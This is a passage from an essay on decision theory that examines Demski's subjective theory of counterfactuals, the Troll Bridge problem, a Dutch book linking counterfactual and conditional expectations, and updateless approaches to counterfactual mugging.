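Eisenstat took Troll Bridge as an argument for giving the agent separate counterfactual beliefs. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski explains that he long resisted this because he wanted to know which logical counterfactuals were correct, but he came to think that this was the wrong place to start. Probability theory requires a person's beliefs to fit together, so that, for example, the probabilities of rain and no rain tomorrow add up to 1, but it leaves open how likely rain is. Demski's subjective theory of counterfactuals similarly looks for the few constraints that any rational set of counterfactual beliefs must satisfy.

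He writes C(A|B) for "if B were the case, A would be the case". The basic axiom is

C(A|B) and B → A,

which means that if a counterfactual's condition holds, its consequent must be true. Demski had used the same axiom for observation counterfactuals in the Happy Dance problem. An agent can test a counterfactual about one of its own actions by taking the action, but the axiom puts no limit on what it believes about actions it doesn't take.

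This freedom is enough to let the agent cross the bridge. In step 2 of the proof, an agent that had proved that crossing gives −10 would cross only if arithmetic were inconsistent. But an agent that chooses by its counterfactual beliefs could have that proof, still expect +10 from crossing, and cross for that reason. Its crossing would no longer imply that arithmetic is inconsistent, so the argument can't go on to apply Löb's theorem. There is then no proof that crossing gives −10, and the agent's conditional probabilities can also favour crossing.

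Demski contrasts this with the inferential theory, on which working out the consequences of an action is the same as working out what follows from new information. An agent might add "I cross" to its axioms, for instance, or condition on it. Almost any version of the inferential theory fails in Troll Bridge. Demski was surprised that Taylor's non-realism seemed to combine the two theories, because he thought the two started from very different intuitions.

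A realist will probably object that coherence is too weak a requirement. Take the agent that waits on heads but would have tossed a second, fair coin on tails. Someone who is 90% confident that it would have paid can satisfy the axiom, since the agent never saw tails. Elstein and Williams (2014), in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, argue that conditional chance is a norm for counterfactual supposition, and by that standard the right number here is presumably 50%. Demski can reply, using his analogy, that theories of probability also allow coherent but silly beliefs. But because the subjective theory allows such beliefs, it can't by itself settle a dispute about what the agent would have done.

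### A Dutch book

Demski thinks an agent's counterfactual expectations should also equal its conditional expectations. He argues that if they differ, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against the agent, which is a set of bets that the agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss.

We can see how this works in a small version of Newcomb's problem, with a perfect predictor, $1 in the first box, and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or two, so it gives the $10 a probability of 0.5. If it reasons causally, it believes that its choice can't affect what is in the box:

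| | Counterfactual expectation | Conditional expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $5 | $10 |
| Take both boxes | $6 | $1 |

Before the agent decides, a bookmaker offers it a bet that pays the agent's winnings from the boxes minus $5 if it takes one box, and nothing if it takes both. By the agent's ordinary probabilities, the bet is worth 0.5 × ($10 − $5) = $2.50, so the agent is willing to buy it for $1.

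While the agent is deciding, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for 50 cents. The agent now values the bet using its counterfactual expectations. If it takes one box, it expects to win $5, so the bet is worth $5 − $5 = $0. If it takes both, the bet pays nothing. The agent therefore prefers to sell whichever it chooses, and it is certain to have lost 50 cents. The bookmaker needs to know only what the agent believes.

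*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) makes a similar case against causal decision theory. It describes a single choice where following the theory loses money on average, then extends this to a Dutch book over time.

Demski's argument applies only if the agent gives the action some nonzero probability just before it decides. A causal reasoner who looks at the table and knows that it always takes the better option will be certain that it takes both boxes. A bet on one box is worthless to it from the start, so the bookmaker can't sell it that bet. Demski accepts this, but he thinks that real agents are rarely certain what they will do, and that a decision theory should also give good advice to agents that aren't certain.

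In some cases it also seems right for the two expectations to differ. Suppose an agent always prefers the left path, which has a utility of 0, to the right path, which has a utility of −10. It takes the right path only when a cosmic ray damages its circuits, and the damage lowers its utility by another 1,000. Its conditional expectation for the right path is −1,010, because taking that path is a sign of damage. Its counterfactual expectation is −10, which is surely the utility it would get from choosing the right path.

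Demski answers such cases by arguing that a difference between the two numbers gives the agent a reason to try the action. If the agent sometimes takes the right path deliberately, most of its trips along that path won't involve a cosmic ray, and the conditional expectation will move towards −10. He expects the two numbers to converge if the agent cares enough about the future and isn't afraid that the action is a trap. This is plausible for choices an agent faces repeatedly, but it doesn't apply to a choice that comes up only once or to an experiment too dangerous to try.

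### Agreement in fact

If the Dutch book argument is right, counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree. Defining one as the other would be the simplest way to ensure this, but the agent would then fail in Troll Bridge. Demski therefore proposes that they should agree in fact but not by definition. Both should favour crossing in the real world. But if the agent supposes that there is a proof that crossing gives −10, its conditional expectation for crossing should fall, while its counterfactual expectation need not.

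The basic axiom isn't enough to make them agree, as Demski shows with repeated rounds of the $1 and $10 game. Suppose the agent mostly believes that its choice has no effect on the box. In one round it takes a single box and gets $10. The axiom requires its expectation for taking one box to become $10. But the agent now also believes that the box was full, so it concludes that it would have got $11 by taking both. Any part of the agent's belief system that bet that taking both boxes would have paid only $1 now seems to have lost, even though it was right about every round the agent could observe. Demski wasn't sure that this would go on forever, but he couldn't find a way for the better hypothesis to win.

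His preferred solution is for the agent to learn from conditional bets, which return the stake if the condition fails. A bet on what happens if the agent takes both boxes would be cancelled whenever it takes only one, so the causal hypothesis couldn't profit from rounds that never happened. The hypothesis that the box matches the agent's choice would then gain from the rounds that were actually played.

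But proofs affect the value of ordinary conditional bets. Once the agent proves "cross → −10", a bet on any other result of crossing becomes worthless, and the Troll Bridge problem returns. Demski wants conditional bets whose value changes only when the agent crosses and sees the result. This break with the ratio formula, which Demski calls a "radical rejection", is bigger than Hájek's, because Hájek keeps the formula wherever it gives an answer. Demski later described one way to construct such a bet and admitted that it sounded like a huge hack.

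A commenter argued that a cleverer troll could defeat any solution of this kind. The troll could blow up the bridge if the system the agent uses for counterfactual reasoning, whatever it is, was inconsistent. If that system is anything like ordinary logic, the agent can repeat the original proof inside it. Demski replied that the system could be very weak, since he places few constraints on counterfactual beliefs. He conceded that his theory allows a rational agent to cross but does not require it, and that an agent with the wrong initial beliefs might still refuse.

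Demski wrote that the problem was "mostly settled" apart from the mathematics, but also that he hadn't constructed a theory with the properties he wanted. His proposals concern what an agent expects from its actions once it has observed its situation. None of them deals with counterfactual mugging, and he left updateless reasoning as a separate problem.

### A statement or a number?

Whether the subjective theory can keep A(obs) as a variable depends on what C(A|B) is. If C(A|B) is a statement, an agent can put an observation in the condition and an action in the consequent. C(pay | tails) is then an observation counterfactual, which can be true or false after the coin lands heads. An updateless agent could condition on C(pay | tails), or combine it with C(wait | heads) to describe a policy.

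A commenter asked Demski why he didn't use a counterfactual probability instead of a counterfactual statement, that is, a number for how strongly one would expect A if B were the case. Demski said he had been leaning towards this and hadn't distinguished the two carefully. He thought the main difference was that a statement, unlike a number, can be part of a longer sentence. He had hoped the probability of the statement would always equal the number. But he recognised that Lewis's proof rules out the corresponding equality for ordinary conditional probabilities, and said his own version might be "deranged" for similar reasons.

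The choice matters more here than Demski's reply suggests. An agent that has only the number can decide whether to cross a bridge by comparing the numbers for crossing and not crossing. But to evaluate paying on tails before it sees the coin, it needs something to suppose, which a number doesn't provide. A non-realist would be more comfortable with the number, because it describes only the agent's expectations. So the version of the theory that can express a policy looks more like realism, although Demski could still say that only coherence can make one belief about the policy better than another.

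### Asking the agent more than once

Demski returned to updateless reasoning in a later essay, *coherent care*. It distinguishes advising an agent that is already in some situation from designing an agent that will face a problem. A decision-point is a situation as the agent sees it, consisting of its beliefs, preferences and available actions. A decision procedure is a function from decision-points to actions. A decision problem takes a whole procedure as input and returns a utility and a record of what happened. It can call the procedure at several decision-points but has no access to the procedure's code.

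In counterfactual mugging, for example, the problem can evaluate the procedure on tails even after the coin lands heads. A designer can run the problem once with a procedure that pays and once with one that refuses, and compare the results. This also seems to avoid the difficulty with going left or right, because replacing one procedure with another changes which action is returned but isn't evidence that the designer was already in a luckier world.

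Demski adds a condition he calls calibration, which requires roughly that the beliefs the problem gives the agent match what happens when the agent uses its decision procedure. The usual smoking story, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, can fail this condition. An agent that follows causal decision theory smokes with or without the lesion, so the correlation it is supposed to believe in doesn't hold for agents like itself. Demski thinks it is unfair to criticise a procedure for its choices in a problem that describes it wrongly.

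The designer chooses the procedure here, so A(obs) is a variable from the start. As with earlier updateless theories, someone first has to specify the problem, including how the world responds to each procedure. Demski notes that the best procedure depends on a prior, which the agent isn't given as part of the problem. The world's response can't depend on the agent's code, so it must be the same for two programs that implement the same function. The definition therefore excludes a troll that inspects the agent's reasons for crossing. When Omega asks about tails after the coin has landed heads, the procedure's answer is an actual event in the problem. If nobody asks, the procedure's output for tails affects neither the utility nor the record.
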